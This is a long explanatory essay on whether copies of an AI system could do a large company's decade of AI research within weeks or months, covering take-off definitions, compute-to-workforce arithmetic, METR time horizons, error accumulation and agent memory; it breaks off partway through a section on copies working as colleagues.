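# A large company's decade of AI research done by one AI system: what a rapid take-off of this kind requires and how plausible it is

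## The picture: a company's whole staff, one problem, ten years

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often illustrate very fast progress by imagining a large company whose entire staff is AI. A general AI system, one that can do nearly any intellectual work people do at a computer, runs as thousands of workers at once. They all work on building better AI, and within weeks or months they do what would take human employees ten years. The resulting system is better at AI research than its predecessor, so it does the next ten years' worth of work even faster.

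AI research here means all the work of making better AI systems: ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and their evaluation. Many writers call it AI R&D. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. *Take-off* is the transition from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI that is far beyond them, and it is rapid if it takes months or less.

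Writers define take-off differently, and where they start the clock affects how fast it looks. A reporter for Fortune (2025) defined it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. The forecaster Tom Davidson measured it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post by a more sceptical writer. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks is well short of a human expert, so the same events look slower on Davidson's measure than on the one used here.

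The "ten years" in the picture is ambiguous too. It could mean the total labour of a 10,000-person company over a decade, which is 100,000 work-years of about 2,000 hours each. About 274,000 AI workers, each running day and night at human pace, would do that much work in a month. But no single worker would have worked for longer than a month, and adding workers does little to speed up a project in which every step depends on the one before. "Ten years" could also mean that each of 10,000 AI workers does ten working years of its own, step after step, within the month. Each would then have to run day and night at about 27 times human pace. Forecasters call these ten years *subjective time*, meaning the time a human would need for the same sequence of thought and work. The term implies nothing about whether the system experiences anything.

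### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Before training, it is a very large set of adjustable numbers with no useful content. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023), a profile of the head of OpenAI in The Atlantic, explains the training of a language model with a small example. An untrained network given the words "The day after Wednesday is" may continue with "purple", while the training text continues with "Thursday". The training program measures the gap between the two and adjusts the numbers slightly to make "Thursday" more likely next time. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. The model makes its own attempts at these problems, and the training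 program reinforces the ones that succeed.

The big training run comes late in a process that starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's design or a new way to prepare the data. A full-size test would cost too much, so researchers train small models with and without the change and extrapolate from the difference. They combine the changes that hold up and commit to a large run, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and staff of several AI companies. Then they evaluate the result, look for faults and start again with new ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes much of modern science similarly in *Automating AI Research* (2026): scientists choose a direction they want evidence about, run experiments and sanity-check the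 results.

Once training ends, the model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it many times at once. The company picture depends on this. A firm that wants a thousand more engineers must find, hire and train them, while a developer that has trained one competent AI engineer can load the same file onto more chips. Each running instance is a *copy*, which forecasters count as one worker. Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Training uses vastly more computing power than running a single copy, so the chips that trained the model can then run a very large number of copies.

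AI progress comes partly from more and better chips and partly from better software. Chan and colleagues use "software" to mean the data, algorithms, code and working methods of AI research, including ways to train or run models more efficiently on existing chips. New chips require factories and data centres that take years to build, but a software improvement can be used in the research almost at once. If it halves the computing power that each copy of the AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

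The company picture essentially describes a take-off driven by software, since weeks or months leave hardly any time to build a chip factory. This is why there is interest in a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

### Where the picture comes from

The picture is a common illustration with no agreed author, and its parts have different origins. The oldest part is the loop in which machines design better machines. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. According to *How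 AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Alan Turing had seen the same possibility, but the argument was purely theoretical in their day. The argument also leaves open how long each design takes and whether the second improvement is as large as the first.

Good imagined a single mind superior to any human one, whereas the company consists of many workers who may each be no better than a good human researcher. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. The company starts with only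 speed and numbers, and quality comes later as the product of its ten years' work. This starting point is easier to accept than Good's because it doesn't assume superhuman insight, but the argument then depends more on the claim that many fast, ordinary researchers would find their way to something better.

The comparison between AI and a large corporation entered the discussion in 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest ...". The ten years refer to the date of the forecast, about 2033, not to an amount of work. The comparison also covers productive activity in general, not AI research in particular. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in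 an interview for The Atlantic's profile of Altman. He described an "autonomous corporation" whose constituent AIs would work and communicate at high speed, and mused that one such corporation would be as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles, though he gave no calculation for the number.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes the workers in the most detail. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is one AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote employee can, and it carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks without supervision. The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together as human colleagues would. At those speeds, a copy would finish ten working years in between twelve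 weeks and a little over eight days, if it never had to wait. Amodei expected delays. He rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments take time, data run short, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and human habits change slowly. He also rejected the idea that extra intelligence would add very little.

Most of that essay concerns medicine and economic development, where progress depends on slow steps such as growing cells and running clinical trials for years. AI research avoids some of these delays because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. This is one reason Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate it before most other work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei now pictured the country as 50 million people. He said that AI already wrote much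 of Anthropic's code, and that the company might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own.

The decade of research comes from Altman, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that the pace of progress would obviously be very different if people could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He gave no date or probability for this. A decade of research in a year is ten times the normal rate, and a decade in a month is 120 times. Altman was writing about researchers who use AI as a tool, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI system that rewrites its own code unaided. The Fortune reporter placed him in the camp that expects a slow take-off, or at least a fairly slow one.

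Altman's decade also differs from the company's, because he spoke of ten years' worth of results, while the company puts in ten years' worth of labour. If that labour runs into delays or dead ends that extra workers cannot shorten, the results will fall short of a decade's. Altman, Sutskever and Amodei all led the work of companies that were trying to build such systems and had to raise money for it. They knew more than outsiders about what was coming next, and they had reason to find it impressive. Their statements are good evidence of what the companies are aiming at, but much weaker evidence that it will happen on schedule.

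### Three claims in one picture

People who argue about this picture often treat three claims as one: that such an AI system could exist, that it would greatly speed up AI research, and that this speed-up would lead to further speed-ups. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

Even if an AI system could do everything the staff of a large AI company does, research might speed up only modestly, because it also takes experiments, and experiments take chips. A million new researchers sharing the existing chips may design far more experiments than anyone can run. Amodei compares this kind of shortage to an air force that has run out of planes, where more pilots are not much help.

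A large gain could also happen once and then level off. In an invented example, the AI staff does in twelve months what human researchers would have done in ten years. If its successors are so much better that the next advance of the same size takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, the whole series would take only two years, though in practice it would run until it met some limit outside the software. But if every advance leaves harder problems behind, the second might take eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, even with better researchers. A decade of AI progress in a single year would still be momentous, but it would not be an explosion, because each later advance would take longer.

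The self-feeding claim rests on a two-step loop that Chan and colleagues describe. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. Older technologies had such loops too. Better computer chips, for instance, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work the machines would do. Chip-design software speeds up engineers who still do a large part of the job at human pace. As AI systems take over more of AI research, each improvement in them speeds up a larger share of the work.

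Evidence for one of the claims may be of little use in judging the others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes a short history of how the company's staff build its AI model, Claude. From 2021 to 2023 people wrote the code themselves. For the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots into their files, and from 2025 coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps on their own) wrote and edited code, sometimes whole files. This history is directly relevant to whether an AI system could do the staff's work. It is weak evidence of how much faster the models improve as a result, and it doesn't settle whether the improvement compounds.

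For the whole picture to come true, with a decade's progress in weeks or months and a faster repeat after it, six things must hold:

1. **Enough workers and speed.** The developer's chips must run enough copies, each of them fast enough, to supply ten years of a large staff's work in that time.
2. **Sustained joint work.** The copies must divide up long projects, pass on what they learn, catch one another's mistakes and stay on course for what amounts to years. Amodei's definition asks only for tasks of up to some weeks.
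3. **Nearly complete automation.** AI systems must do almost all of AI research, the choice of problems and the judgement of results included, because any task left to people goes at human speed and can hold up everything that depends on it.
4. **Useful returns to extra labour.** More and faster researchers must produce more progress. If they mostly repeat one another's work, or if the work will not divide into parallel parts, ten years of labour buys much less than ten years of results.
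5. **Enough experiments, data and time.** The chips must suffice for testing ideas as well as for running the workers, the models must have something new to learn from, and training runs that now last months must become shorter or less necessary.
6. **A loop that does not fade.** Each generation of AI must add more to research capacity than the next advance demands, and must go on doing so for long enough to carry AI far beyond human experts.

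## From chips to workers and working years

The first requirement on that list, enough workers and speed, is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A chip produces a certain number of tokens per second, and a day's work takes a certain number of tokens, so a simple formula turns a stock of chips into a workforce:

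$$N = \frac{C \times t}{w}$$

Here *N* is the number of workers and *C* is the number of chips that run trained models. Developers call these chips *inference compute*. Each chip produces *t* tokens per second, and one copy of the AI system needs *w* tokens per second to work at human pace.

Outsiders can estimate *C* to within a factor of about two from power use and company accounts. The value of *t* depends on the model, the chip and how fast each copy has to run. The least certain quantity is *w*. Nobody can count how many tokens a researcher's job takes, because people do not think in tokens and no AI system yet does the whole job.

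### Total labour and serial time

A company of 100,000 people that works on AI for ten years puts in 1 million work-years. At 2,000 hours per work-year, that is 2 billion hours, or 20,000 per employee. An AI copy can run for all 8,760 hours of a calendar year, so 100,000 copies working at human pace would finish in about 2.3 years. They would have to work at about 2.3 times human pace to finish in one year, and at about 27 times human pace to finish in a month.

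If only the total hours of work matter, more copies can replace faster ones. A million copies working at human pace supply the same 2 billion hours in 83 days.

| Copies | Pace (human = 1) | Calendar time | Work-years per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.3 years | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 1 year | 10 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 1 month | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 83 days | 1 |
| 2,740,000 | 1 | 1 month | 0.37 |

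Every row supplies the same total labour, but the rows differ in *serial time*, the amount of work that can happen one step after another. In the 83-day version, no chain of thought or trial and error can be longer than one work-year, even if copies pass the work between them, because the whole project lasts only 2,000 hours. Extra copies can divide up a search for bugs in a large codebase, but not a line of research in which each attempt depends on the last.

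### How many workers today's chips could run

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applied the formula to one company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). Drawing on press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s (an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a common unit). About 44% of this computing power, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, ran models.

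They then estimated the output of those chips in two ways. At realistic efficiency the chips could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token. That gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar number. Around 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, come to about 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for other customers brings the total to about 20 trillion. Their median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 per second for each H100 equivalent.

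They also estimated the tokens per worker in two ways, which gave very different answers. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate OpenAI's chips would do the work of 80 million people, but only if a model gets as much done per token as a person does. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a human programmer an hour. An eight-hour day of work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the chips would do the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

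Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A worker here means eight hours of work a day, so 7 million of them would supply the example company's 2 billion hours in 36 days. The same work would take about 20 months with 400,000 workers and about 20 hours with 300 million. Another method divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same chips amount to only about 100,000 workers, although the figure for the brain is very uncertain too.

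OpenAI has acquired many more chips since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. About half of the company's computing power in 2025 went to inference. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the median workforce would rise to nearly 13 million. Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.58 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, so other companies could also run a workforce of roughly this size.

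Chan and colleagues follow Epoch AI's method but base the tokens per worker on a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If OpenAI's chips produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, they could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. At the central estimate, the researchers would complete the company's decade of work in under two weeks.

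The second estimate takes its method from the first, so the two are not fully independent. Also, 500,000 tokens is only the amount the models wrote in up to a day, and an expert-level system might have to write far more to do what an expert does in that time.

These workers are also hypothetical. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI could already do in 2025, and even much newer models fall short of a general employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI capabilities.

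The chips are also already in use, since most of the 19 trillion tokens a day were for customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that moved all its inference chips to research would have to stop serving its paying customers.

### Why speed is harder to buy than copies

Dividing total tokens by tokens per worker gives the same answer whether the copies are many and slow or few and fast. But in serial time, each copy's output speed limits how quickly it can work through a problem, because each token a model writes normally depends on those before it. The next table shows the output each copy would need under different assumptions about how many tokens an hour of human work takes.

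| Tokens per hour of human work | Human pace | Ten years in one year | Ten years in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (human thinking speed) | 8 tokens/s | 19 tokens/s | 228 tokens/s |
| 62,500 (AI research benchmark) | 17 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s | 476 tokens/s |
| 100,000 (METR tasks, low) | 28 tokens/s | 63 tokens/s | 761 tokens/s |
| 1,000,000 (METR tasks, high) | 278 tokens/s | 634 tokens/s | 7,610 tokens/s |

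Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, writes 52.8 tokens per second according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on its launch. Its fast mode runs at roughly 2.5 times that speed, or about 130 tokens per second. That would be fast enough to do ten years' work in one year, unless an hour of human work takes several hundred thousand tokens, but too slow to do it in a month on any of the assumptions. If an hour of human work takes 30,000 tokens, the fast mode runs at about 16 times human pace, within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times. If it takes a million, the fast mode runs at half human pace.

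This comparison is rough, partly because the token counts come from other models. It may be too strict, since a model reads much faster than it writes and a worker can run parts of its task in parallel. It may also be too generous, because it leaves out the time a copy spends waiting for programs and experiments to finish.

Better models don't automatically work faster, either. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer or act, and users can choose among five levels of reasoning for Opus 5. If a copy writes ten times as much reasoning before each step, it may choose better steps, but at the same output speed it takes ten times as long to choose them.

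A developer can speed up each copy by giving up some of the chips' total output. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, and it can then use them to write the next token for many copies at once. Handling copies in large groups raises the chip's total output but slows down each copy, as Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains. In small groups, each copy gets its tokens sooner, but the chip spends more of its time fetching numbers and less calculating. *Memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, therefore limits how fast a copy can run.

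SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents to measure how a chip's total throughput changes with the speed each user gets. Its *GLM 5.3 H200 vs MI355X* gives results for GLM 5.3, a large open model, on AMD's MI355X chip. The chip processed 17,397 tokens per second in total when each user received 82 per second, 8,075 when each received 145, and 4,423 when each received 208. Most of the tokens in these totals were input that the system had already processed and stored, so the totals are a poor measure of how much the model wrote, but the ratio between them is still informative. Making each copy 2.5 times faster cut the chip's total throughput to about a quarter, so a developer that wanted this speed without losing any total labour would need almost four times as many chips.

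The penalty for running agents faster seems to be much smaller at low speeds. In the Artificial Analysis test, systems built from NVIDIA's GB300 chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model. They served about 91,500 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, according to the news site Forkast, and 61,400 at 30 tokens per second, according to NVIDIA. At the higher speed, each agent ran 50% faster but the systems served a third fewer agents, so total output was almost unchanged.

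Those results also show how much *t* depends on the type of chip. At 30 tokens per second, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents, so 100,000 copies would need about 1,740 chips. For the H200, from the previous generation, NVIDIA gives 1.4 agents per chip, so the same number of copies would need about 71,000 chips. The comparison probably overstates the newer chip's advantage, because NVIDIA supplied the GB300 set-up itself, whereas Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

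Part of the difference comes from how much memory the chips have. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan, Ibarra et al., 2026) describes recorded coding sessions in which the median request to DeepSeek V4 contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced only 413 tokens of output. To avoid processing the whole input again at each step, the system stores the results of earlier calculations, and every session needs its own store. In one test with 384 sessions, a system of B300 chips found 91% of the stored results it needed in fast memory. A system of B200 chips, which have less of that memory, found only 73% with 196 sessions and relied more on slower memory.

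*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the usual models of chip performance, which are based on arithmetic and bandwidth, leave out this limit on capacity. The paper identifies communication between chips as the next bottleneck. A copy that had worked on a project for subjective years might need to keep far more material at hand than a copy in these coding sessions.

Fast output is getting cheaper, though. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $150 per million output tokens for the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* lists $50 for Opus 5's fast mode, which it describes as the same model with more computing power per request. Newer hardware may bring a larger improvement. NVIDIA claims that its Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the GB300's total output per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

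Small models can already run much faster. Artificial Analysis plans to test one, gpt-oss-120b, at up to 2,000 tokens per second, and it bases its speed targets on services already on the market. That would be fast enough to do ten years of work in a month if an hour of human work took 100,000 tokens. But a small model may need more tokens for the same work, or be unable to do it.

### If the first expert-level system is expensive

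The estimate of 20 million researchers assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. The first one could need far more. It might be a much larger model, reason for much longer, or make many attempts at each step and keep the best. If it needed 100 times as much, the same chips would support 200,000 researchers, and Chan and colleagues' range would run from 20,000 to 2 million. With 200,000, the example company's decade of research would take about 3.4 years instead of 12.5 days.

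That rules out finishing the decade of research in weeks or months, at least at the start. The AI system would still amount to a very large research staff. In its estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, Epoch AI put total headcount at frontier AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. An expert-level system at 100 times today's cost would add about twenty times as many workers as those companies employ, or twice as many at the bottom of the range.

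Money might limit the developer before chips did. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The GPT-5 figures are customer prices, and a developer's own costs may be lower. At $1 to $10 an hour, 2 billion hours of AI work would cost $2 billion to $20 billion. At 100 times the price, an hour of AI work would cost more than an hour of an engineer's time, and the total would be $200 billion to $2 trillion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on computing power in 2026. A developer would probably save a system that expensive for the problems that its cheaper models could not solve.

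How long the penalty lasted would depend on how quickly running costs fell. A September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a hundredfold penalty would disappear in about 1.8 years. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and open-ended research may not get cheaper as quickly. Chan and colleagues also point out that some of the decline in earlier price data came from better hardware. A take-off with a fixed stock of chips would not get those savings.

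How the system uses the extra computation also affects its speed. If it makes 100 attempts at each step in parallel, it uses 100 times as many chips but need not take much longer. If it reasons 100 times as long before each step, each copy also becomes 100 times slower. A copy that would otherwise work at ten times human pace would then work at a tenth of human pace, and would complete less than half a work-year in a calendar year of nonstop running. Buying more chips would let the developer run more of these slow copies but would do little to speed up each one.

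## Whether many copies can work as a company for years

A developer that could run millions of copies of an AI system would have many workers, but how much they could do together as a company is a separate question. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, predicted that the "workforces" of the leading AI companies would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, the vast majority of them AI.

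To replace a human staff for ten years, a set of copies would have to do more than put in the same hours. They would also have to match the other things a staff does, or find a way to do without them. Employees remember why an idea failed five years earlier. New hires learn the code and find out whom to ask. Managers divide the work and combine the results, colleagues catch one another's mistakes, and somebody decides which projects to stop. People also disagree, so a firm seldom relies entirely on one hunch.

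### The length of task that AI can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the usual measure of how long a job AI can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans typically take, that the model completes half the time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs AI agents six separate times on each task and fits a curve that predicts their chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them all. The human time indicates how hard a task is, not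 how long the AI runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

METR's time horizon measures serial work, the part of a company's decade that extra copies cannot shorten. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier work.

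In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with the tasks it had. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can do jobs that would take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

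One person's decade of work is 20,000 hours. That is 10.3 doublings from 16 hours and 9 doublings from a 40-hour week. Estimates of the doubling time vary. In January METR (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, while Anthropic gives roughly four months. If the trend simply continued, the horizon would reach ten working years after the following times:

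| Doubling time | From 16 hours (May 2026) | From 40 hours (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 months | 3.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 196 days | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |

These dates deserve little trust because the calculation treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the steps are unequal even within METR's existing range. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Nobody knows how hard the steps between a week and a decade are,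 because nobody has a set of ten-year tasks with recorded human completion times.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares them with figures that AI companies have published about their own research. He estimates that agents can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

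Differences in measurement explain part of this gap. The people METR timed were new to each task, and according to Naam, an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a day's task in METR's suite may be an hour's work for an employee. The 80% threshold also makes the horizons much shorter than the usual 50% threshold does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon closer to two hours than to 16 minutes, but still far below a week.

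A company's decade of work consists of many separate tasks, so a developer would not need a model with a 20,000-hour horizon to get it done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about ten working hours per fix, which is within the horizon of Anthropic's models at the time. The difficulty lies in work that can't be divided into such short tasks.

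### Whether errors pile up

Why should an agent that can do one day's work be unable to do ten days' work, one day after another? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents have a constant chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. A long task is then a chain of small ones, and one failure ruins the whole. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

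$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T}$$

A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task a quarter of the time and a 160-hour task, about a month's work, 0.1% of the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon would complete a ten-week task 0.1% of the time. Ord found that this formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. He took this as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

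He has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as before. If it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, an agent would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the failure rate were constant. A person with the same horizon would succeed about 20% of the time.

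OpenAI's figures show a similar slow decline in success as tasks get longer. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If they failed at a constant rate per hour of work, they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if agents don't become less likely to fail the longer they work. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task but much higher in some tasks than in others. The long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy kind, so average success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

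To separate the two explanations, Zhao looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeeded. No model's failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For five leading models in METR's older task suite, there was evidence that the rate rose, which would mean that errors tend to compound. In the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The study is a single-author preprint, and it assumes that a long task is like a short one that carries on, which METR's data cannot confirm. A better test would give agents the same project at several lengths.

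None of these curves should be extrapolated to ten years. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With Hamilton's value of *k* for people, their chance of completing a 20,000-hour task would be less than one in ten billion. But people do complete ten-year research programmes, because they check their work as they go and redo what went wrong.

Success on a long project depends heavily on how reliably failed work is caught. Suppose a 160-hour project has ten stages, and an agent gets each one right half the time. If a checker catches every failed stage and the agent tries again, the project always succeeds and takes about 320 hours on average. If the checker catches 90% of failed stages, the project succeeds 39% of the time. If it catches a third of them, the project succeeds less than 1% of the time.

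Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so Claude probably catches a larger share of ordinary mistakes. But people wrote much of that code, and Claude may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

The example also assumes that every new attempt has a fresh chance of success, which is often untrue. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. More attempts would help with the tasks where results varied, but a thousand copies of GPT-5 would probably still fail at the third it never solved.

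### Memory and learning on the job

A language model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time. By 2026 several developers offered windows of about a million tokens. In the benchmark of AI research tasks that Chan and colleagues used, models wrote about 62,500 tokens per hour of human work. At this rate, a copy would fill a million-token window after the equivalent of 16 hours of human work, even if it read nothing. Ten years of such work would come to 1.25 billion tokens, or 1,250 full windows.

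Agents get round this limit by keeping notes. When the window fills up, the agent writes a summary, starts a new window with that summary, and looks up older files when it needs them. Human companies do something similar, since few employees stay for ten years and much of a company's knowledge is in its code, records and manuals. In principle, a project could continue through 1,250 windows as it does through several generations of staff.

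A summary keeps only what seemed important when the agent wrote it. After a failed experiment, the agent may note in one line that the method didn't work and leave out the details that would explain the failure three years later. A new employee usually overlaps with their predecessor for a while and can ask them questions afterwards, but a copy that starts with an empty context window has only the files.

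Notes are also a poor substitute for skill. METR says that the human completion times in its tests are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would take than to what someone who knows the project would take. If experience makes people up to ten times faster, as Naam's comparison allows, much of a long-serving researcher's value lies in knowledge that METR's tests leave out. A copy that had to relearn the same things every few days would waste much of its speed.

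To learn as an experienced employee does, a model would have to change its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same however long it works, but its developer can later train it, or its successor, on records of the copies' work. This could be a great advantage over human learning, since 100,000 copies collect 100,000 days of experience in a day, and every new copy could start with the lessons of all of them.

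Training on those records also carries risks. Someone has to decide which records contain good work, because a wrong lesson would spread to every copy. New training can weaken skills the model already had, so the developer must test it again. If each copy learned separately instead, the copies would come to differ, and the developer would have to find a way to combine what they knew.

Time horizons provide little evidence of how well any of this would work over years. METR runs an agent on each task six times independently, so the agent gains nothing from its earlier attempts. A useful test would keep a group of agents on one project for months and measure whether later work went faster or better than earlier work.

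### What copies gain and lose as colleagues

In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people pay too much attention to how clever individual AI systems will be and too little to what they could do together. He argued that managers could be copied as well as engineers. The head of a large firm sees only a small part of what happens in it, whereas an AI chief executive could put copies of itself in every team and combine what they learned.

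Copying would remove the need to hire and train staff, along with some other familiar problems of large companies. The copies have no careers or departments of their own to protect, and since they are identical, they should easily interpret one another's notes.

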